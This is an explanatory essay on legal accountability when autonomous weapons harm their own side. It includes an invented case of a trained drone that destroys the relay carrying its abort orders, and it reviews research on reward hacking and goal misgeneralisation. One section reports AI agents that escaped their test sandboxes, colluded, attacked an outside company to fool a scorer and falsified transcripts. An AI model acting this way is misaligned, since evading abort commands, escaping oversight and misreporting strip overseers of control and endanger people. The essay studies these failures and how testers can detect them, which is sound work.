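# Legal accountability when autonomous military systems harm their own forces

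## The problem and the people who might answer for it

Legal accountability for autonomous military systems means deciding who must answer, and under which rules, when a weapon that picks its own targets does harm that nobody ordered. Most writing on the subject is about harm to civilians, but such a weapon can also kill soldiers of the side that launched it or destroy that side's equipment. Several bodies of law and practice might then assign responsibility. Many states must review new weapons before using them, and some have further rules for approving autonomous ones. After an incident, armies investigate, commanders may face criminal or disciplinary charges, and the injured or bereaved may sue the state or the manufacturer. These rules also matter before anything goes wrong, because people who expect to answer for a failure have a reason to look for it in testing.

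Friendly fire, which official texts also call fratricide, is an attack that hits one's own or allied forces by mistake. Own-force harm is a wider term that covers any death, injury or damage that a military system causes to its own side's personnel, equipment or infrastructure, whether or not it fired a weapon. For example, a drone that crashes into its own side's fuel store causes own-force harm.

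An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a definition of this kind in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, and the US Department of Defense uses nearly the same one in Directive 3000.09. In the ICRC's description, a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. A weapon can meet the definition without artificial intelligence, as a mine does. The definition excludes a drone that only steers itself or locks on to a target its operator has already picked.

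A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or simulated experience rather than from written rules. Learning and autonomy are separate properties. A mine is autonomous but not learned, while image-recognition software that suggests targets to an officer is learned but is not an autonomous weapon. Weapons that are both learned and autonomous are the hard cases, because engineers cannot tell from the code what they will do in situations their training did not include. The ICRC considers using a weapon tantamount to blind firing if the user cannot understand, predict or explain its output.

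Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a broader definition in *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They would count the software that directs other weapons as well as the drone or missile that delivers the explosive. The proposal has some merit for cases of harm to a military's own forces, because a program that assigns targets to dozens of drones could send all of them against a friendly position even if each drone worked perfectly.

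### How far autonomy had gone by late 2026

By late 2026 both Ukraine and Russia had used drones that chose their own final targets, and people had died in at least two of these attacks. Ukraine sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024, according to remarks the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy made to New Scientist, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*. They struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, 2026). On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, gives the evidence that nobody was steering it. The drones in that attack carried cameras and Nvidia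 minicomputers but no antennas, and none of the roughly six in its group was transmitting. Investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and choose a target there, such as a propane tank. Such weapons were still the exception. Until then, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stretch of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. Ukraine was also running tests in Crimea. In September, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported a similar strike by a Swedish drone, which relied on a map that a person had drawn.

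The evidence for both fatal attacks comes from interested parties. Kokhanovskyy, the source for one, makes drones, and Ukrainian officials and experts examined the wreckage from the other, in Zaporizhzhia. The Times reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other Russian drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone used in the fatal Zaporizhzhia attack does not appear in their article.

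Specialists' accounts of the technology also seem to conflict. As recently as 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* treated fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concluded in April that Russia had likely fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and kept using it despite civilian casualties. Two months later, Bondar and Mande wrote that no one had fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone, though Russia had come closest. Much of the difference comes from how autonomy is defined. The June brief uses an engineering standard, under which a person gives the drone a goal and the drone plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. The legal definition requires only that the weapon select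 and engage a target without further human action, so even a crude drone can meet it.

### Four causes of own-force harm

An autonomous weapon can hit its own side for at least four reasons, and the law may treat them differently.

The simplest cause is operator error, where a person misuses a working weapon, for instance by typing the wrong coordinates. The second is breakdown, such as a jammed rudder or a crashed program, after which the weapon no longer does what its makers built it to do. The third is misidentification, where a person or a machine mistakes a friend for an enemy, as when American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The fourth and least familiar is goal misbehaviour, in which the system competently pursues something other than what its makers and users intended. Its parts work and it may recognise every object correctly,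 but training has left it with the wrong aim.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives a first-hand account of a misidentification that involved no learned weapon. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, the snipers reported movement and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. An investigator of such a case can ask the familiar questions of what the officer believed and whether that belief was reasonable on the information available. For operator error, the investigator can ask whether someone was careless, and for a breakdown, whether the maker or the maintenance crew did a bad job. These questions all fit goal misbehaviour poorly, because it may involve no slip, faulty part or mistaken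 belief about the target.

The causes can overlap, and an enemy can trigger some of them. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. The Zaporizhzhia strike most resembles a breakdown, or at least poor flying. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and blew up short of its target. It was apparently heading for the kind of object its operators wanted it to hit.

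None of these incidents is a case of a learned weapon attacking its own side through goal misbehaviour. The drones near Bakhmut killed enemy soldiers, the one in Zaporizhzhia killed civilians, and the Rangers' mistake was a human one. A lack of public cases would still be weak evidence of safety. Outsiders know how the Russian drones worked because Ukrainian investigators had the wreckage and found an unencrypted computer in it. After own-force harm, the wreckage usually stays with the army that launched the weapon. Even that army may sometimes be unable to tell what happened. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when jamming has cut a drone's link, nobody can verify afterwards what it saw or targeted.

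### The relay-station case

The following case is invented, so that each body of law can face the same facts.

A defence ministry wants a drone that can destroy enemy air-defence radars. The ministry's programme office, which buys the system, sets its requirements and accepts it from the maker, writes a performance requirement that specifies what share of radars the drone must destroy, how quickly, and under how much jamming. The company making the drone may choose how to meet that requirement. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions in a simulator and training strengthens those that earn a high score. Each destroyed radar earns points. Enemy jammers sometimes interrupt a simulated attack, so the drone learns to destroy them too, because this raises its score. An abort order from the operator also cuts an attack short, but in the simulator the order always comes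 from a station far out of the drone's reach. The company ends all training before delivery, so the drone does not keep learning in service.

The drone passes its acceptance trials. A military lawyer reviews it and finds it lawful for use against radars in areas without civilians, and the army releases it to units for operational use. A year later a battalion takes it to a new, mountainous theatre. Ridges block the direct radio link, so the battalion puts a relay station on high ground, inside the area where the drone will operate. Two of the battalion's soldiers and one from an allied army run the station.

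The battalion commander orders a launch against a group of enemy radars, and an operator supervises the flight. Partway through, the operator has doubts about one target and sends an abort order. To guard against fake orders from the enemy, the abort takes effect only after a second, confirming signal. Before that signal arrives, the drone turns, destroys the relay and kills all three soldiers. Then it flies on and destroys the radars.

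The drone's records later show that it had correctly classified the relay as a communications station. No part of the drone had broken, and the operator had followed the procedure. The cause is goal misbehaviour. On the first day, though, an investigator who saw the remains of a mast covered in antennas would probably guess that the drone had mistaken the relay for a radar.

| Actor | What they knew | What they could have done |
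|---|---|---|
| Company | How the scoring worked; that the drone attacked jammers that interrupted it; that no simulated run put the source of abort orders within its reach | Run tests with that source in reach; build in a fixed ban on firing at friendly equipment; tell the programme office about the jammers |
| Programme office | That its requirement measured destroyed radars and little else; that the trials used a direct radio link | Demand tests for goal misbehaviour; limit approval to the conditions of the trials; order new trials before the move |
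| Reviewing lawyer | The intended targets, the intended setting and the trial results, but nothing about the scoring | Ask how the company had trained the drone; make approval depend on a fresh review for any new theatre |
| Battalion commander | Where the relay stood and who was in it; that the drone had official approval; that its manual described attacks on radars only | Mark the ridge as off limits in the drone's mission plan; move the relay; choose another weapon |
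| Operator | What the screen showed, including the sudden turn | Very little once the drone had turned, since the only means of stopping it ran through the relay |

Small Wars Journal's discussion of the 2024 Ukrainian test names three parties who might answer for such a killing: the programmer, the commander who launched the weapon and the government that permitted the test. The relay-station case has more candidates, and none of them knew all the relevant facts. The company knew that the drone attacked things that interrupted it, but did not know that a friendly relay would be within its range. The commander knew exactly where the relay was, but not what behaviour training had produced. Either fact alone looks harmless. In 2009 Ramos could tell a superior at once that the order to fire had been "my decision and my responsibility", but nobody in the relay-station case decided to strike the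 relay, which is why some writers speak of a responsibility gap. Yet four of the five candidates could have prevented the deaths earlier, mostly by fairly ordinary means.

### Own troops as victims

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, give the relay's crew little help. Many of the rules on fighting apply to "attacks", which Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines as acts of violence "against the adversary", so a strike on one's own radio relay does not clearly count.

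The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, and that every strike it then makes must comply with the rules on attacks. The commander activated the drone against an enemy, so one could reply that the rules applied from launch onwards, wherever the missiles ended up. Even if that is right, the rules do not help the crew much. They forbid attacks on civilians and on fighters who are out of the fight, such as the wounded, the sick and those who are surrendering. The rule of proportionality weighs expected harm to civilians against military advantage. None of these protections covers three healthy soldiers on duty at a military radio station.

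Most of the new limits that the ICRC wants states to adopt would not have protected the crew either. The ICRC asks states to restrict the types of target, keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and require human supervision with the means to intervene in time. The relay-station drone hunts radars, which are among the least controversial targets for such a weapon, in an area without civilians. A human also supervises it until it destroys the link needed for supervision. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain comes closer to addressing the problem. That ban would protect soldiers as well as everyone else, provided that someone noticed the drone was unpredictable before it was fielded.

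The gap is understandable, because the laws of war mainly restrain what armies do to their enemies and to bystanders, and an army hardly needs a treaty to make it spare its own soldiers. Goal misbehaviour weakens that assumption. The army in the relay-station case wanted to protect the crew but did not know that its drone was a danger to them. The crew must therefore look mainly to national law: approval rules, military discipline and claims for compensation. Their own state often writes the rules, runs the investigation and defends against the claim. The allied soldier's family is in a somewhat different position, because a second government may take up their case.

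## How a learned system can come to attack its own side, and how testers look for it

The blame the army deserves in the relay-station case depends partly on whether it could have found out what its drone would do. Researchers understand fairly well how training can leave a system with the wrong goal. They have deliberately caused this in simple video games, but detecting a wrong goal in a finished system is harder.

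*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes two ways in which training can go wrong. Goal misspecification means that the reward, the score that training is designed to raise, does not capture what the designers want. Goal misgeneralisation means that the system learns a goal that looks right in training but is wrong in use, which can happen even with a perfect reward. A system can have both problems, as the relay-station drone does.

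### A reward that leaves something out

If the designers leave something they care about out of the reward, training does not penalize the system for harming it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets over and over for points and never finished the race.

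An invented example shows how a friendly relay could become worth attacking. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for destroying a radar and nothing for anything else. Operators abort 30% of flights, and every other flight ends with a destroyed radar. A drone that always obeys averages 7 points per flight (0.7 × 10). Now suppose the relay carrying the abort orders is within reach, and destroying it loses the drone 1 point in time and ammunition. Once the relay is gone, no abort order can arrive, so the drone destroys a radar on every flight and averages 9 points (10 − 1), 2 more than it would by obeying. The three soldiers do not affect the score because nobody gave them a value.

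Under this reward, the drone gains more by attacking to cut operators off when they abort more flights. If they aborted only 10% of flights, obeying and attacking would both average 9 points. At 50%, attacking would average 4 points more.

The obvious fix is to deduct points for destroying a friendly relay. Any deduction above 2 points makes obeying the better choice. With a deduction of 3, attacking the relay averages 6 points and obeying averages 7. The company could instead award points for each abort order obeyed. The award would have to be more than about 6.7 points, since 7 + 0.3 × 6.7 is roughly 9, the average for attacking with no deduction. It would also have to be less than the 10 points for a radar, or the drone would do best by provoking abort orders.

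Either repair works only if the simulator contains relays for the drone to practise on. In the company's simulator, the abort orders came from a station far out of the drone's reach, so the drone never tried to attack it and would never have lost a point for doing so. If engineers added relays within reach, the drone would learn to spare relays like those. But if they were all truck-mounted masts on flat ground, the drone might still attack an allied army's relay of another design on a mountain ridge.

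### A goal that fits the training but not the world

The relay-station drone's experience with jammers fits two goals equally well, "destroy enemy jammers" and "destroy whatever interrupts the mission". As long as every interruption within reach comes from an enemy jammer, both goals lead to the same flights and the same score, so nobody can tell from the score which one the drone has learned. The two goals first led to different actions on the ridge.

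Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points (10), so the reward exactly matched the intended goal. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end because it had learned to go right.

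Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the program far more likely to go after it. A maze game required more variation. In training, the cheese the program had to find was always in the top right corner, and the program later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position around the corner during training did not change this behavior until the positions covered quite a large area.

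In a third game, the program had to collect keys to open chests, and only opened chests earned points. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. Langosco and colleagues then gave the program twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were now useless. This experiment is the closest to the relay-station case, because the drone had also learned to pursue something that was originally only a means to an end, in its case silencing transmitters.

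*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added further examples and a broader definition. It defines goal misgeneralisation as what happens when a system in a new setting can still do what its designers intended, but its behaviour fits some other goal. Which goal a system ends up with depends on chance, such as its random starting settings, and on which patterns its design makes easy to learn.

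One of their experiments shows why this can be worse than a breakdown. A program had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow a training partner that always knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the program followed that one too and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe its own score. When they instead turned its view of the world upside down, it got stuck. A program that does nothing useful usually scores about zero, but the one that followed the wrong partner scored far lower. The difference is roughly that between a weapon that stops working and one that competently attacks the wrong target.

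In another of their games, a program earned points by collecting apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but no points. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around, so collecting shields was usually wise. In 200-step episodes, the program often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. A 25-step acceptance trial would have revealed little of this problem. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

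Later researchers have looked for fixes. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the coin experiment with 100,000 training levels, then let a modified program keep learning, without being told its score, in levels where the coin could be elsewhere. That program learned the intended goal. To copy this, an army would have to let its drones learn from each new theatre, but the company in the relay-station case ends all training before delivery. If an army did allow further learning, the drones it used would differ from the ones it had tested.

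*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that randomly varying the training levels, the standard method, still produced wrong goals in simple grid worlds. This method optimises the average score. Suppose a friendly relay is within reach in one simulated flight out of 1,000, and attacking it scores 3 points less than obeying. The attack lowers the average by only 0.003 points, so training may never correct it. The paper favours training that concentrates on the levels where the program falls furthest short of the best possible score. This proved more robust but did not always find the ideal behaviour.

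All of these were small programs in toy environments. They show that the mechanism is real, but a defence ministry cannot use them to estimate how often it would occur in a weapon.

### Agents that attacked their own company's computers

A much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well AI agents it had built (models that carry out tasks by themselves) could exploit security weaknesses. The agents got out of their isolated test computers and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI, they gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. They also attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. No person had directed them to do any of this.

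*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the attack on Hugging Face but not the compromise of OpenAI's systems. The three investigators, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had received tasks that could not be solved as intended. These agents soon found another way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would check how they had done it. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

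Both routes to goal misbehaviour probably contributed. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that fed into the main model involved, and that the training had then reinforced it, as one would expect from a reward that measures results and not methods. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised messages began as a generalisation from other training, in which agents were supposed to work together. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while some others refused to take part, so the agents did not simply fail to understand what people wanted. METR had seen something similar a year earlier, reporting in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) that models which cheated in its tests were aware that users did not want them to.

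According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. OpenAI also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute told it about a test, begun on 25 July, in which models from OpenAI and another laboratory went beyond the permitted scope.

How OpenAI found out about the attack is as instructive for assigning responsibility as the attack itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not know of the breach until a week after it happened, although one of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what those signs meant. The relay-station case has the same weakness, where nobody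 passed on what the company knew about the jammers.

The agents also tampered with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. A drone's control software would have no obvious way to do this, but an inquiry into the relay's destruction would rely heavily on the drone's own records.

These agents were language models with far broader abilities than any drone autopilot, and OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about how often weapons will misbehave. It does show that goal misbehaviour can survive a company's active efforts to train it out, and that it can damage the company's own equipment.

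### A thought experiment and two boat accidents

Well-known episodes from the US military can look like further examples, but on the public evidence none of them involved a learned goal.

The first example, which was only a story, comes from *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, Robinson and Bridgewater's report on a conference that the Royal Aeronautical Society held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. According to the report, one speaker, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force, described a simulated test of a drone whose job was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. In his account, the drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred result. It came to treat a "no-go" from the human as interference, and attacked the operator.

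The story went viral, and on 2 June the Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, called it "a hypothetical thought experiment" (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). The Society then added a correction to its report, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces. In the correction, Hamilton admits misspeaking and explains that the thought experiment came from outside the military. Hamilton adds, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" to see that the outcome is plausible.

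The relay calculation supports Hamilton's claim that the scenario is plausible, since a reward that counts only destroyed targets can give a system a higher score for attacking its chain of command. The episode is not evidence of how any real drone behaved, but it makes it harder for a programme office to argue in its defence that, after 2023, nobody in the military had thought of the danger.

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a US Navy drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone surged forward, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the accident. The Navy told the outlet that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it. In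 August, The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributed the command to "a human participant". Reuters, citing a person with direct knowledge, blamed a combination of software failures and human error.

*Project Maven*, journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the Pentagon's use of AI, describes a drone overturning the boat that was towing it. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints the passage. The drone's autonomy mode should have stayed off until the boats were well out to sea, but somehow it came on. That mode required the drone to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, which it could not do while tied to the towboat. It sped off, swerved back and forth in front of the towboat and overturned it. Then, for reasons that remain unclear, it turned and advanced on the capsized boat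 at speed. Another captain steered into its path, and a third boat picked up the man in the water, who escaped serious injury.

Manson also reports that the safety investigation found an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that released the lock on the autonomy mode. This reconciles the two explanations, because the 80-metre rule took effect after the mistaken command, in a situation it did not suit. People had programmed that rule into the boat, so it was not a learned goal, and it cannot explain why the drone came back. Among the causes of own-force harm, the accident therefore belongs mainly under operator error, with some faulty software if Reuters' source is right.

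The repairs were also simple. Engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. A learned goal is harder to fix because no line of code contains it.

In another Navy test a few weeks later, a drone boat built by Saronic stalled, and one built by BlackSea hit it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters' source attributed the crash to the same mix of causes. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats.

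### Testing for the wrong goal

National rules require some testing before armed forces field an autonomous weapon. But testers cannot find goal misgeneralisation if they only repeat the conditions of training, however long the trial lasts. The CoinRun program, for example, would have passed any number of trials with the coin at the right-hand end, as it was in training.

Testers therefore need unfamiliar environments, especially ones that separate things that always occurred together in training. For the relay-station drone, interruptions and the enemy always occurred together. A good test would include a friendly transmitter that interrupts the mission and an enemy jammer that does not. If the drone attacked the transmitter and ignored the jammer, the testers would know that it was targeting whatever interrupted its mission. But they would have to think of this pairing first, and a complex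 system has a great many such pairings.

The command link needs tests of its own. Testers can cut the link mid-flight, delay a confirming signal, send contradictory orders from two stations, or route orders through a relay the drone can reach, and then watch whether the drone turns towards the source of its orders. Engineers can run most of these tests in a simulator, then use an unarmed drone to repeat any that give worrying results.

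Another method, the reward audit, requires no flying. Someone outside the design team reads the scoring formula, lists what earns and loses points, and works out whether any forbidden act would raise the score. For the relay-station drone, little more than the arithmetic given earlier would show that friendly soldiers and equipment counted for nothing in the score. But the auditor needs the company's scoring formula, which neither the programme office nor the reviewing lawyer had. An audit would also have missed the problem in CoinRun, where the program learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

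Inspecting the network can catch some of what an audit misses. The CoinRun program had a "critic" that estimated how well things were going and an "actor" that chose the moves. When Langosco and colleagues examined the critic on 950 images, it gave high values near the end of a level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. This would have shown an inspector that something was wrong. The critic seemed to rate positions next to the end wall highly, so the researchers made that wall passable to see whether the program would stay there. It ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to go right, even though the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, so anyone who inferred the program's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

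Testers can also read the reasoning that a language model writes out as it works. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it was not running those monitors on those tests. Small control networks like those that fly drones normally produce no written reasoning, so this method would be of little use in the relay-station case.

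Finally, testers can run monitored trials, in which the real system operates under observation and people can stop it. The means of stopping it should not depend on anything the system can reach or disable. The relay-station operator could stop the system only through the relay, and the captain of the towboat in California had no way to take control of the drone. A separate cut-off, such as a timer that disarms the weapon unless it keeps receiving permission, would limit the harm even if testers had misjudged the system's goal. But it would also make the weapon useless under heavy jamming, which is when armies most want autonomy.

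### How much a clean record proves

If a drone completes all its trials without attacking anything friendly, the strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials. If the drone's true failure rate is *p* per flight, the chance of *n* independent flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians conventionally set the upper limit on *p* at the rate that would give such a clean record only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

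| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not excluded | Failures that rate would cause in 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 390 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Three hundred clean trials exclude only failure rates above 1%. A drone that attacked its own side once in every 200 flights would have a 22% chance of passing all 300. This is not very reassuring for equipment that an army uses thousands of times. Simulation can supply far more trials, but the result depends on how closely the simulator matches the real world.

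The bound also applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled. If none of the 300 flights had a friendly relay within reach, they provide no evidence about how the drone behaves near relays. If six of them did, only those six count, and a 39% failure rate near relays remains possible. The trials must also be independent. Flying the same route in the same weather 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300, because the same trained network tends to do the same thing each time. If the company retrains the drone, the earlier flights were tests of a different system.

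### When a system recognises the test

Testing assumes that a system behaves in trials as it would in use, but some AI models can tell the two apart. According to MINT Research (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model Opus 5 raised the possibility of being tested, unprompted, in 9.8% of cases. When asked, it reliably distinguished tests from real use.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, those trials are not evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and testers should leave them out of the count. Dropping 9.8% of 300 trials would only raise the bound from 1% to about 1.1%. But 9.8% is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If it recognised 90% of the trials, only 30 would count and the bound would rise to about 10%. If it recognised them all, there would be no bound. Testers usually cannot tell how many trials the model recognised.

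Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be for customers. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while attempting the same kind of tasks that had led to the July incident. Running the model with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Tests without those protections still accurately showed how the model behaved on OpenAI's own research computers, where the harm occurred.

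The same problem can arise even if a drone does not understand that it is in a test. The relay-station drone had a direct radio link in every acceptance trial, but in the mountains it had a relay within reach. It behaved well only in the trials, even though it hid nothing from the testers. With a simple system like this one, testers can at least list what changes between the test range and the battlefield and then vary each item. If a model can pick up on cues its testers have not noticed, they also need to observe it in ordinary use.

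## What the international duty to review new weapons covers

Tests that might have exposed the relay-station drone's goal take time and money, so it matters whether any law requires a state to run them. The most obvious candidate is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to check whether new weapons are legal. It is one of the few laws of war that also apply in peacetime. However, it concerns legality rather than safety, and a legal weapon can still be very dangerous to the soldiers who use it.

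### How a review works

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The drafters left the key terms undefined. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) examines how states and scholars have interpreted them.

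A weapon is an instrument that can carry out an attack, and states generally include the sensors and software that the attack depends on. A "means" of warfare is other equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan includes in this group Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli programs that suggest targets to human analysts, but excludes software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. A "method" is the general way forces use a weapon, such as sending drones in swarms, and does not include the tactics of a particular unit.

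The duty begins when a state studies a weapon, which includes paying a company or university to research one. A review at that stage can be fairly light. It should be closer during development, and the state must review the weapon again before it enters service. A state that buys a finished weapon must do its own review and cannot rely on the opinion of the seller or another government. One writer quoted by Buchan warns that sellers "may well make impressive assertions" about a weapon's accuracy or legality.

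The reviewer judges the weapon by its normal or expected use and can ignore possible misuse. The fact that a soldier could murder prisoners with a rifle, for example, does not make rifles illegal. The reviewer first looks for a rule about that specific kind of weapon, such as the ban on blinding lasers, and then applies general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

A state must not field a weapon if the law would forbid every normal use of it, and must restrict the weapon if the law would forbid only some uses. For example, Buchan says a reviewer should approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for use against unoccupied structures and vehicles. Article 36 only requires the state to determine whether the law would forbid the weapon's use, and the prohibition comes from whichever other rule the weapon would break. The article doesn't name an outside body to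 check the state's conclusion. States may assign the review to a committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander, and they usually keep the results secret.

### States inside and outside the Protocol

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but many probably ignore this part of it. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons.

The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains Article 36, yet both review new weapons. The US Department of Defense does so as a matter of policy, and the US government has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. US reviews cover only weapons and weapon systems, so a program that suggests targets could escape review unless it is an integral part of a weapon. A separate US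 directive on autonomous weapons adds other checks. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure its weapons are lawful, but it has not accepted that customary law requires them.

The ICRC has argued since at least 2019 that states outside the Protocol also have a duty to review weapons. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which practically every state has joined, requires states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the laws of war, and a state can hardly do this without checking its weapons. Buchan agrees but considers this duty narrower than Article 36, because it applies only before a weapon is fielded and covers only the laws of war. Article 36 covers every rule of international law that binds the state. Its wider scope matters when a weapon harms a state's own forces, because any rule that protects those soldiers is likely to come from outside the laws of war.

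### Whether danger to one's own side counts

On the most natural reading, Article 36 does not require anyone to assess whether a weapon will hit its own side. The reviewer must determine whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use, and no rule of the laws of war forbids accidental harm to one's own troops. The usual definitions of a weapon also concern harm to the enemy. Lawyers define weapons by their capacity for attacks, which the Protocol limits to violence against the adversary, and a 1979 US Army regulation on weapons reviews refers to effects on "enemy personnel, materiel, or property".

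Buchan points out that Article 36 does not require a technical review of how well a weapon works, or an ethical, policy or economic review. A lawyer could therefore, without making a legal mistake, approve a grenade with a fuse that sometimes burns too fast. The grenade might kill many of the soldiers who throw it, and a ministry would be foolish to buy it, but throwing it at enemy troops would be legal.

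There are at least four ways in which the danger might still enter a review, though none of them is very secure.

The laws of war ban weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. In an October 2025 position paper, the ICRC took the view that this ban covers any autonomous weapon too opaque for people to understand, predict or explain what it will do, either during legal review or when a commander uses it. The ICRC thinks the ban would probably cover swarms whose behaviour emerges from machine learning. A lawyer who accepted this position would have to reject an unpredictable drone regardless of whom it endangered.

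The ICRC also considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing what objects, other than the intended targets, could trigger a strike. This rule is for commanders, but a reviewer who wanted them to be able to follow it would have to ask the maker what else could trigger a strike. That question is also close to ideal for the relay-station drone. The company knew the drone attacked jammers, so an honest answer would at least have shown that radars were not its only targets.

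This ban, however, exists to protect civilians. Article 51 of the Protocol describes indiscriminate attacks as those of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. A drone that is dangerous near friendly soldiers but never flies near civilians does not fit this description. The Protocol also defines civilian objects as everything that is not a military objective, but this definition probably does not cover an army's own equipment. A lawyer could argue that an army's own relay is a civilian object because the army gains no military advantage by destroying it, but the same reasoning would make the army's tanks civilian objects, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

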